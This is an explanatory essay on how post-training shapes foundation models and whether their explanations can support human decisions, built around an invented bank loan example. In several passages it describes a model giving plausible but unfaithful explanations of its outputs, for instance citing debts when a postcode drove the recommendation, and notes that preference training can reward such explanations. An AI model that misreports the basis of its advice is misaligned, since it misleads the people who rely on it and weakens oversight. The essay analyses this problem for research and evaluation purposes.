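# Can people understand post-trained foundation models well enough to rely on them for decisions?

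## What is a post-trained foundation model, and why is it called a black box?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data, such as much of the public web, and then adapts to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021. Most foundation models that advise people at work are language models, which take in and produce text, so one model can summarise a contract, suggest a diagnosis or comment on a loan application. The initial training on broad data is called pretraining, and all later training is called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from work done after pretraining, including refining the model for specific tasks.

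Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see, or cannot make sense of, what happens in between. Foundation models fit this description even when every number inside them is public. This is a problem for anyone who gets advice from a model and has to make the decision.

For example, a bank might license a language model from an outside developer and train it further on the bank's past loan files, each of which pairs an application with a staff member's decision. A loan officer then gives the model an application from the owner of a small café who wants $40,000 for a new kitchen, and the model outputs "decline". The officer may follow or reject this advice, but either way the decision letter goes out under her name.

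### Weights, activations and features

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by other numbers, mixes information between tokens and applies simple fixed functions. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token.

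The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the intermediate results of these multiplications. They depend on the input text, so the café owner's application produces different activations from the next applicant's.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model on a stretch of text and compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. The quantity to make small is

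loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token xₜ after seeing the tokens before it. An algorithm nudges every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody writes a rule about debt or income at any point, and nobody decides what a particular weight is for.

A lender using an old-fashioned credit scorecard might add 30 points for a steady job, subtract 40 for a missed payment and turn down anybody with a total under 200. Each number on the card has a label, which a person chose before setting the number, so a loan officer can read the reason for a refusal off the card. A weight in a language model has a position and a value, say 0.013, but no label, and the same weight is also used in calculations about recipes and sonnets. A printout of all the weights and activations would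 completely record how the model arrived at "decline", but it wouldn't give the officer a reason she could pass on to the café owner.

Researchers therefore look for larger units than single numbers. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tracks something a person can name, such as missed payments or text in French. They look for directions because a single activation often rises for several unrelated things. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It takes the activations at one point in the model, a list of numbers x, and rebuilds them approximately as a sum:

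x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant list of numbers, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ, which is zero or more, is how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder may have many thousands of features, but its training penalises it for using many at once, so only a few of the fᵢ are above zero for any given text. This is why it is called "sparse". Researchers then read the texts where fᵢ is high and give feature i a name. For the café owner's application, the sum might contain a lot of "missed payment" and a little of "restaurant trade", which a loan officer could at least read. The names are guesses, though, and the sum is only approximate (≈) because the features leave something out. Researchers have to measure how much of a model the features capture.

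### The stages of post-training

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a loan application, the model might well write a second loan application. Post-training trains it to answer requests instead, and developers usually do this in stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, describes a typical sequence of fine-tuning on examples, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose developers publish its training data, describes the same order and reports gains at each stage.

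Supervised fine-tuning comes first. It requires examples of good responses, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. The developer collects prompts with such responses and continues training much as before, now lowering the loss on the responses. The collections are large. *OLMo-Detect* gives 939,344 prompts for the mixture used to train two versions of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. The examples for *Olmo 3* include long, machine-written "thinking traces" that teach the model to produce a chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer.

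Preference training uses a different signal, namely which of two answers a person likes better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt and the developer fits a separate reward model that predicts their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

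If both answers have the same score, a rater is equally likely to pick either one, and if A leads by two points, about 88 raters in 100 would pick A. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), works without a reward model. It uses triplets of a prompt, a preferred answer and a less preferred one, and raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the other. *WildTrace* (2026), another study of how to detect training data, describes the result as human preference encoded in the model's weights.

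In the basic form of this training, the developer records only which answer the rater chose. A rater may have preferred answer A for being correct, for being polite or for being longer, and the record looks the same in each case. The choice of rater matters too, and *Large Language Models* lists a narrow population of labellers among the limitations of RLHF. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) says that a human always chooses what a model is trained towards, and that people who evaluate answers for reinforcement learning are "imposing their judgment in the models". His opponent in that exchange, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, criticises what gets rewarded. He complains that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises imperfect measures such as user approval, in a post that Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) translated into Spanish.

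Some tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, don't need a rater because a simple program can check the result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such a program replaces the learned reward model and gives each attempt a binary reward, pass or fail. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, describes three rounds of this training. The first used a mixture of school-level word problems, harder competition problems and prompts with constraints that a program can check. The second used only the word problems, and the third only the competition problems. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a muddled derivation that reaches the right number is rewarded the same as a sound one. *Olmo 3* extends reinforcement learning to prompts whose answers no program can verify, which again requires some form of judgement.

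A firm that buys access to the finished model may fine-tune it again on its own files. Often it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes far less memory. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that firms increasingly train models on the expert work of their own employees. One example is Schneider Electric, an electrical services company whose engineers used to review sensor data and help tickets from factories by hand and write reports with recommended repairs. Schneider trained a tool on those documents, and it now drafts the recommendations.

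At the invented bank, the training signal at this stage is what past loan officers decided, not who would have repaid. The bank never found out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and the real reason for some of those rejections may have come up in a phone call that nobody wrote down. So "decline" means, at best, that officers at this bank tended to decline applications like this one. The loan officer would like to know how the café owner's application resembles the others, but the output doesn't include that.

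### Why the box is black

People use "opaque" for several different obstacles, and a remedy for one of them can leave the rest in place.

Sometimes the developer withholds access. Companies that sell leading commercial models mostly let customers send text and get text back, but keep the weights and training data private. The bank may be able to fine-tune such a model through the developer's service without seeing its weights. The developer restricts access for policy and commercial reasons, and could end the restriction by publishing the weights and data, as was done for the OLMo models.

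A published model is still too complex for people with full access to understand, including the engineers who built it. They can inspect any weight, but no weight is labelled with what it does. A commenter on a blog post about opacity, who works in operations research and explains mathematical models to decision-makers, contrasts language models with other kinds of model. With a traditional optimisation model, an expert can examine a case and show how the inputs combined to give the output. This is harder with an ordinary machine-learning model, but that model was at least trained to answer one specific question by one specific measure. A language model is first trained to predict text, then trained further towards measures that the company may not disclose. A bank may then use it to answer questions about loans, which it wasn't specifically trained to do.

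Even a readable calculation can be too long to check before the decision is due. In the blog post *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) calls a process opaque when the responsible person cannot survey the steps from a known input to a known output in time. He calls this Humphreys opacity, after the philosopher Paul Humphreys. He writes that neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps as it runs, and that it is by no means obvious they could do so afterwards in every case that matters. The largest version of OLMo 2 has 32 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about a thousand years to reach the first token of "decline".

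On this definition, opacity depends on who is trying to understand the model and how much time they have. Auditors with six months might learn a great deal about the bank's model that a loan officer with twenty minutes could not use. Schliesser also worries about how failures can be investigated. Aircraft carry flight recorders, also called black boxes, so that investigators can reconstruct a crash, but he sees no equivalent for language models. Investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to an error and still be unsure which instructions or internal states led to that output. It is a separate question whether people may reasonably rely on such a system anyway, as they rely on human experts whose thinking they cannot survey either.

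### Faithful and plausible explanations

The obvious response to a black box is to ask for an explanation, meaning anything given to a person to show why a model produced an output. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. These two properties are easy to confuse.

Suppose the loan officer asks the model why it recommended "decline", and it answers that the café's debts are high relative to its income. This is plausible, since she has read hundreds of refusals on that ground. She then lowers the debts in the application and runs it again, but the output is still "decline". When she restores the debts and changes only the postcode, the output changes to "approve". The explanation was not faithful, or at least left out something important, because it never mentioned that the postcode affected the recommendation.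 Without the two extra runs she would have had no way to tell, since the explanation would have read the same if it had been faithful.

A faithful explanation can also fail to convince. A list of four thousand activations with their exact contributions to the output might be perfectly faithful, but no loan officer would find it convincing or even legible. A short faithful explanation might sound silly, for instance that the output depended on the word "hopefully" in the covering letter. A loan officer might dismiss that as a glitch, even though it was the most important thing she could have learned about the recommendation.

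Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people whether they are convinced, but measuring faithfulness requires evidence about the model. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is arguably worse for the officer than none, since it gives her confidence in a recommendation whose actual basis she might have rejected.

### What is at stake at work

Acemoglu and colleagues give an economic argument for caring about this. They want "pro-worker" AI, which they define as technology that makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They illustrate this with three imagined tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person with a screwdriver through each step, so the worker contributes little beyond seeing and handling the parts. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained technician, who still needs experience to do the job. A third helps trained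 technicians learn to maintain spacecraft. The bank's model could similarly direct an untrained person or assist a trained one. If the loan officer approves whatever comes up on the screen, her role is like that of the untrained maintenance worker.

Their case for tools that assist trained people rests partly on reliability. A tool that replaces an expert has to work almost flawlessly, but one that assists an expert can be far from perfect and still help, as a stethoscope helps a doctor. They conclude that AI is not ready to automate most expert work, because the decisions are too nuanced and high-stakes to delegate to "opaque systems that operate on their own discretion". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the economist Gabriel Unger make a similar argument in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, and add that real collaboration poses technical problems that researchers intent on automation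 tend to ignore.

The paper's field evidence is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the average time to complete a maintenance report has halved with the Schneider tool, but they rely on one published account and interviews with the company, and they say that no data exist to assess the tool's effect on wages directly. Their argument also has a gap. They raise opacity as a reason against delegating decisions, but a system is just as opaque when it only advises. A doctor knows what a stethoscope does, and a builder who doubts a laser level can check it against a spirit level, but the loan officer has no comparable way to understand or check "decline". They do acknowledge that some pairings of people and AI perform worse than either would alone. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act* reports that, at a panel, Acemoglu and the computer scientist Zana Buçinca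 called for explanations specific to the worker's field and for safeguards against blind reliance, such as asking users for their own hypothesis before they see the model's.

In a response to the paper, Gans objects to the whole category of pro-worker AI, writing that he does not know what it is and is not sure that anyone does. He argues that expertise commands a high price because it is scarce, so a technology that expands what workers can do will tend to make expertise less scarce and therefore cheaper. The definition, however, requires a technology to expand what workers can do while keeping their expertise valuable. The paper sorts technologies into five types and finds only one, the kind that creates new tasks, to be unambiguously pro-worker. It rates tools that let less expert workers do what only experts could do before as mixed, because they hurt the existing experts. Gans replies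 that education does the same. Universal schooling ended the large advantage held by the few who could read and write, and he recalls nobody calling it anti-worker for that. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and holds that AI's effect on labour is a property of the economy and not of the technology.

Gans seems right that the label is hard to apply precisely. Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this when they say that most real technologies combine several of their types, and they give only a "tentative" yes for their own example of a patent-search tool. But his objection concerns wages and the price of expertise. It doesn't address the narrower claim that a person who has to answer for a decision needs some way to tell good advice from bad. If the bank's model raised or lowered the loan officer's pay, she would still have to work out whether "decline"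 is the right answer for the café.

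## What must an explanation do for someone who has to decide?

A loan officer who sees a model's recommendation to decline an application could want an explanation for at least five purposes, and an explanation that serves one well may be useless for the others.

She may only want to know whether something has gone wrong. Suppose the explanation lists three missed payments in March, and she remembers that a fault in the bank's software wrongly recorded missed payments for hundreds of customers that month. She has good grounds to distrust the model's advice to decline, although she still has to work out whether the café would repay. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the medical example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights something outside the lung. They think explanations rarely reveal errors this clearly. Wrong advice often comes with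 a sensible-looking explanation. An officer who rejects advice whenever the explanation is odd will also reject some good advice, because a model can be right even when its explanation is silly.

Checking a recommendation is harder, because she wants to establish that it is correct. If the explanation is that the bank never lends to businesses under two years old and the café was registered more recently than that, she can look up the rule and the registration date in a minute. If the explanation is that the café's debts are high relative to its income, she can check both figures and still not know whether the owner would repay.

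The officer might also want to predict what the model would do with a changed application. The owner phones to ask whether $25,000 would make a difference, or whether it would help to offer her van as security. The officer can edit the application and run it again, as she did with the postcode, but not for every change that might matter.

Then she has to write to the café owner, who wants to know why the bank turned her down and what she could do about it before applying again. Some laws require the bank to give reasons, but the owner would want them anyway.

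Finally, an officer in her first year might want to learn from the explanations so that she can judge cafés better without the model. For that, the explanations must be true of lending as well as of the model. The bank's model was trained on past officers' decisions, so she might hope to learn from it how her experienced colleagues think. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cautions that a model may predict people's choices accurately and attach a plausible rationale to each one without identifying why they made them. The new officer could therefore learn a way of judging loans that none of her colleagues use.

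### When does a person with a model beat the model?

For a decision with two options, simple arithmetic shows how well the officer has to tell right advice from wrong. Let p be the model's accuracy, a_c the share of correct advice that she accepts and a_w the share of wrong advice that she accepts. She makes the right decision when she accepts correct advice, and also when she rejects wrong advice, because only one other option is left. Her accuracy is therefore

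p·a_c + (1 − p)(1 − a_w)

If she simply obeyed the model, she would score p. She does better than that only if

(1 − p)(1 − a_w) > p(1 − a_c)

The left side is the wrong advice that she catches, and the right side is the correct advice that she throws away.

If a model is right on 90% of 1,000 applications, it makes 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. An officer who accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones rejects 45 right ones and catches 50 wrong ones. She scores 90.5%, slightly better than the model. Her colleague accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. He catches 60 wrong ones but rejects 90 right ones, and scores 87%. He is better than she is at catching the model's mistakes, but he would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

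Dividing both sides gives a form that is easier to remember:

(1 − a_w) / (1 − a_c) > p / (1 − p)

The more accurate a model is, the better an explanation has to help an officer tell right advice from wrong. To do better than always following a model that is right 70% of the time, she has to be a bit more than twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. At 90% she has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 99% more than 99 times. If she rejected just one piece of right advice in a hundred from the 99% model, she would need to reject practically all of its wrong advice.

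An explanation that is merely persuasive raises a_c and a_w together without separating them, and when both reach 1 the officer scores p. This may help an officer who scores 80% alone and used to ignore the model, but it can never make her more accurate than the model. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld call this the holy grail, though they accept that a bank which must keep a human in the decision might be content to match the model.

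How often people follow a model's advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Her decisions are 100% accurate if she overrides the model only when it is wrong, but 33.3% accurate if she overrides it only when it is right.

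The arithmetic assumes that rejecting the advice means choosing the other option. A real loan officer could also offer $25,000 or ask for a guarantor, so she might reject a bad recommendation and still make a different mistake. The second term of the accuracy formula must then be multiplied by the chance that she gets the answer right after rejecting wrong advice. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from a model that is right only 10% of the time. Although both can tell perfectly when the model is right, Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% with its help, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. The assumption fits language models even less well. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models' outputs can be partly correct,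 and that some questions people ask them have no agreed right answer.

### What makes reliance appropriate?

Researchers usually say that reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure reliance, adds that accepting all the advice of a highly accurate system isn't appropriate reliance, even if it produces good results, because the person is merely complying.

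To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have done without the advice. If the officer had already decided to decline before seeing the model's advice, her final "decline" doesn't show whether she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records an initial decision and looks only at cases where either the person or the model, but not both, was right at the start. The two measures, both ideally 100%, are how often people switch to the model's answer when only the model was right and how often they keep their own when only they were right.

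Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by its outcome. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the model recommends approving both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the model was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the model is appropriate when a person should expect it to do better than they would. This seems a fairer way to judge a loan officer, who can act only on what she knows at the time.

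The usual definition can also suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose an officer accepts 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice from the model with 90% accuracy. In 1,000 cases she makes 125 mistakes, 80 of them by accepting wrong advice. By the usual definition her main fault is over-reliance, which suggests that she should rely on the model less. But she is right in 87.5% of cases, and she would have been right in 90% if she had accepted all of the model's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports this contradiction in published experiments.

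The paper splits the officer's shortfall into two parts. It defines her reliance level as the probability that she follows the model when it disagrees with her initial judgement. It then calculates three scores: R, for an ideal decision-maker who picks the better of the two judgements as well as the available information allows; Rᵐ, for an ideal decision-maker with the same reliance level as the officer; and B, for the officer herself. She loses R − Rᵐ by following the model too often or too rarely, and Rᵐ − B by following it in the wrong cases. The paper suggests that telling people how accurate the model is might reduce the first loss, and that an explanation is one possible remedy for the second.

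A bank would struggle to make any of these measurements in full, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. It therefore cannot count wrong "decline" recommendations or how many of them its officers accept.

### What people ask for, and how to test it

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications by philosophers, psychologists and others on how people explain things to one another, because he thought most researchers on explainable AI were going by their own intuitions. The finding he stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where Q, the "foil", is what they had expected. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason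 to do either.

People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unstated. The loan officer who asks "why decline?" might mean why not approve, why decline the café when a nearby bakery got a loan, or why decline it this year when the bank lent to it last year. Each question needs a different answer. The most useful foil for her may be her own reasoning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues for building explanations around the person's own reasoning, so that they address where it differs from the model's output.

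Contrast also makes explanations shorter. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" needs to mention only the six legs, not the wings and eyes. Miller found that people usually want one or two causes rather than a complete list, and that statistics alone don't satisfy them. If the officer hears that four in ten cafés like this one default, the officer will still wonder why. Miller also holds that showing the full causal chain inside a model is not an explanation, because a lay user would still have to construct one from it.

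*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that older theories could handle the ones that are. A more practical limitation is that Miller's evidence concerns which explanations people ask for and find natural. It doesn't show that an officer who gets the explanation she asked for will make a better decision.

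In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call for researchers to test explanations, and complain that the field works on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They distinguish three levels of testing. The most convincing and most expensive uses real people on the real task, such as loan officers deciding loan applications. A cheaper level uses lay people on a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations. The cheapest uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as the length of the explanation, which makes sense only if someone has already shown that the stand-in matters to people. They also suggest comparing a machine's explanations with ones people wrote for the same task.

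In "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning", Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the right explanation to depend on how much time and expertise the user has, and on whether she wants to understand one decision or the model's general pattern. They don't think every system needs an explanation. Mail-sorting software can do without one because its mistakes do little harm, and aircraft collision avoidance can because engineers have studied and tested it thoroughly. They think explanations are needed when the designers couldn't fully write down what they wanted. For example, a lender may want fair loan approvals but be unable to define every kind of unfairness in advance.

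### Predicting the model in changed cases

One of the tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim list is to ask people to predict a model's output. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a test called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation passes if someone who has read it can correctly infer the model's outputs for other, related inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model then says that penguins can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

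The test starts with an input, the model's output and its explanation. Someone writes a set of changed inputs, the "counterfactuals", and a person states what the explanation implies for each. She leaves out those for which it implies nothing. For the remaining set C*, the precision of the explanation is

precision = (1 / |C*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

where h(x′) is the output she expects for the changed input x′, o(x′) is the model's actual output, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the officer reads that the bank's model declined the café because its debts were too high. Of ten changed applications, she can infer an output for eight, and the model agrees with her on six of these, so the precision is 75%. The second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the counterfactuals in C*. A rule about debt that covers florists and garages is more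 general than one about cafés in a single street.

A precision of 75% may overstate how much the explanation helps, since random guessing between two outputs would be right half the time, and the officer might have predicted most of the outputs without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) deals with this by having people predict the outputs before and after they see the explanation.

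This test measures how well the officer understands the model, which can help her a great deal. If she can predict that a different postcode would turn "decline" into "approve", she knows when to be suspicious. But the test doesn't measure whether she knows anything about the café. She could predict every output of a bad model and still need some other way to find out who will repay.

### Checking the answer, or improving the decision

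Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. They give the example of a model that predicts there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the model or solve the maze herself. If the model also shows the path, she can trace it in seconds. Many mathematical puzzles also have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check.

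Even in a maze, checking a drawn path can only confirm that a way out exists. If the path runs through a wall, another path might still work. Small changes to the question can also make the check insufficient. If a maze has three exits and the person wants the nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest. The paper conjectures that the model would have to draw the shortest path to each exit. It treats verification as a matter of degree, so a path that is 90% complete would probably still help.

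A loan recommendation is much harder to check than a route through a maze. Whether the café owner repays depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as roadworks outside the door. An explanation can help the officer check the facts and arithmetic behind "decline", but no explanation lets her check the forecast itself. If Fok and Weld are right, this means explanations can help only a little with much professional work.

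*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation purely by how much it improves decisions. Suppose 70 of 100 loan applicants would repay, and a loan officer scores one point for each correct decision. Without reading any applications, the officer does best by approving everyone, which scores 70. Suppose also that an officer who made perfect use of everything in the applications would score 85. The paper calls this 15-point difference the theoretic value of explanation, and no explanation could raise the officer's score above 85.

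Next the bank records what its officers decide when they see the application and the model's output but no explanation. If an ideal statistician could score 82 using only those decisions, the officers already capture most of what there is to know, and an explanation can add at most three points. Those three points are its potential human-complementary value. Finally, the bank gives explanations to a randomly chosen half of its officers and compares the two groups' scores to get the behavioural value. In the paper's example, on whether to do a biopsy after a chest X-ray, the theoretic value was about a quarter of the score achievable without any patient data.

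The paper also proves that an explanation computed from the application and the model's output would not help an ideal reasoner who had both and knew how everything in them relates to repayment. Such an explanation contains no information about the café that wasn't already in them. Anyone who offers an explanation is therefore assuming that the user can't extract all the information herself. This is a safe assumption about a loan officer with twenty minutes, but it means the benefit depends on her limitations as much as on the explanation.

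The two papers openly disagree about verification. Guo, Ustun and Hullman hold that an explanation can help without revealing whether the answer is right, if it leads people to make better use of what they know. A notice that the model is unreliable for new businesses doesn't show whether its answer about the café is right, but it might prompt the officer to give more weight to the full tables she saw when she visited. This is possible, but such a notice concerns the model's general accuracy, and Fok and Weld already accept that knowing a model's track record can improve reliance. Their claim is about explanations of individual recommendations, and testing it requires experiments with people.

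### When a faithful explanation is the wrong one

Faithfulness is not sufficient on any of these accounts, and some hardly require it. A full printout of the model's calculation is faithful but no use to the officer, and any explanation short enough for her to read has to leave out most of the calculation. The readers Miller describes want one or two causes, so if the model used forty, somebody has to choose which to mention. If they leave out the postcode, the explanation becomes readable but misleading.

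Fok and Weld go further and say that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument for it afterwards. The argument is unfaithful to how they reached the answer, but if it is sound, a listener can check it and accept the answer. The same would hold if the bank's model produced "decline" because of the postcode and then cited the rule about businesses under two years old. The officer could confirm that the rule applies and would be justified in declining.

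This works for checking, but it can fail when she writes to the café owner. If she has confirmed the rule and would have declined on that ground alone, she can honestly give it as her reason. If she had no view of her own and followed the model because its explanation about debts sounded right, the postcode decided the case and her letter gives the owner a false reason. The owner might spend a year paying off debts and be declined again. So the officer can do without a faithful explanation only when she has made the judgement herself.

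The conflict is sharper when whoever supplies the explanation wants the user to trust the model. Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation might then serve the supplier better than the true cause. Asking people which explanations they like won't reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues studied explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, and found a correlation of about 0.01 between people's ratings of the explanations and how well the explanations predicted the models' outputs. They concluded that training a model to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations predict its behavior any better.

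## What does post-training change in a model?

Preference training usually adjusts a model's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer the model produces, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E is the average over many prompts and answers. π is the set of probabilities the model now gives to possible answers, and π₀ is the set it gave when preference training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It averages log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the model's own answers, so it is zero if nothing has changed, and an answer that is now ten times as likely as before contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The developer chooses β, and a large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a small one allows bigger changes to gain reward. Developers include the penalty because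 a reward model only approximates what raters like, and hard enough training will produce strange answers that score well but that no rater would choose.

Nothing in the formula refers to how the model arrived at y. If the bank's model attributes a "decline" to the café's debts when it really depended on the postcode, a rater who finds this explanation sensible will prefer it, and training will make similar explanations more likely. An answer that named the postcode might lose that comparison. The developer would need separate evidence of what produced each answer to reward the faithful explanation, and the rater has none. DPO's training objective also leaves out how the model arrived at its answer.

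The formula also has an exact solution, from which DPO starts. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the best possible model satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose A leads by two points, so that about 88 raters in 100 prefer it, and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. If β is 1, the trained model picks A over B 88 times in 100, matching the raters. If β is 0.5, it picks A 98 times in 100, and if β is 0.1, it picks B about once in 485 million. At that last setting, the model's outputs no longer reflect the 12 raters in 100 who prefer B. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern preference collapse. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) similarly argues that training to maximise average reward with no divergence term can leave most of the probability on a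 single output.

### Old machinery or new?

Researchers who first looked inside fine-tuned models mostly found mechanisms that the original models already had. Jain and colleagues (2024) studied small models on artificial tasks and concluded that fine-tuning often puts a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how models track which object is in which box, and found that the fine-tuned versions used essentially the same components as the original, but more effectively.

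These results encouraged the view that fine-tuning mainly repurposes what pretraining built. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for this view as inconclusive, since much of the work covers a single mechanism or a toy model.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it already has. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for both views. In some experiments, a model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than its base model when each had one attempt per problem, but the base model did as well when each had many. This suggests that training only made existing solutions more likely. In another study, the trained model found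 solutions that the base model never produced. To reconcile these results, the survey tentatively suggests that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if earlier fine-tuning has supplied the basic skills.

Whether post-training creates new abilities matters less to the loan officer than to researchers, because she sees one recommendation, not the best of a thousand. If the base model would have produced "decline" once in fifty attempts and the trained model produces it every time, the advice she receives has changed completely, even if the model gained no new ability.

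### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If fine-tuning changes relatively little in a model, people may be able to understand the differences between two versions, even though nobody can yet understand a whole model. Researchers call this approach model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to the way programmers review the changed lines in a piece of software rather than rereading all of it.

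The main tool is the crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It takes the activations of both models on the same text and rebuilds them from one list of features:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ  (before training)

x′ ≈ b′ + Σᵢ fᵢ d′ᵢ  (after training)

The strengths fᵢ are the same in both lines, but each model has its own direction for feature i. If the feature helps to rebuild both models' activations, both directions have some length. If it exists only in the trained model, dᵢ should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore sort features by a ratio of lengths:

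Rᵢ = |d′ᵢ| / (|dᵢ| + |d′ᵢ|)

A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the trained model has it. If the bank compared its loan model with the version it had bought and found a feature with a value near 1 that responded to certain postcodes, it would want to investigate that feature.

Minder and colleagues used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that their first crosscoder classed as "chat-only" were also present in the base model. They were repeating earlier comparisons, which had seemed to find many features that only chat models had.

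The fault came from how researchers trained the crosscoder. To keep the number of active features small, they added a penalty of fᵢ(|dᵢ| + |d′ᵢ|), which grows with the lengths of dᵢ and d′ᵢ. If a feature was present but weak in the base model, setting dᵢ to zero could reduce the penalty by more than it increased the error. The crosscoder could also represent a single concept with a "chat-only" feature for the chat model and a different combination of features for the base model, without increasing the penalty. In both cases, a concept the base model already had appeared to be new in the chat model.

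Minder and colleagues detected these mistakes by taking each supposedly new direction d′ᵢ and finding the multiple of it that best rebuilt the base model's activations. For a truly new feature, that multiple should be close to zero. They then trained a second crosscoder without the penalty on length, using a rule called BatchTopK that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and people could make sense of them. One responds when a user states something false. Another responds much more strongly to a question about when the model was scared than to one about when people are scared. Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

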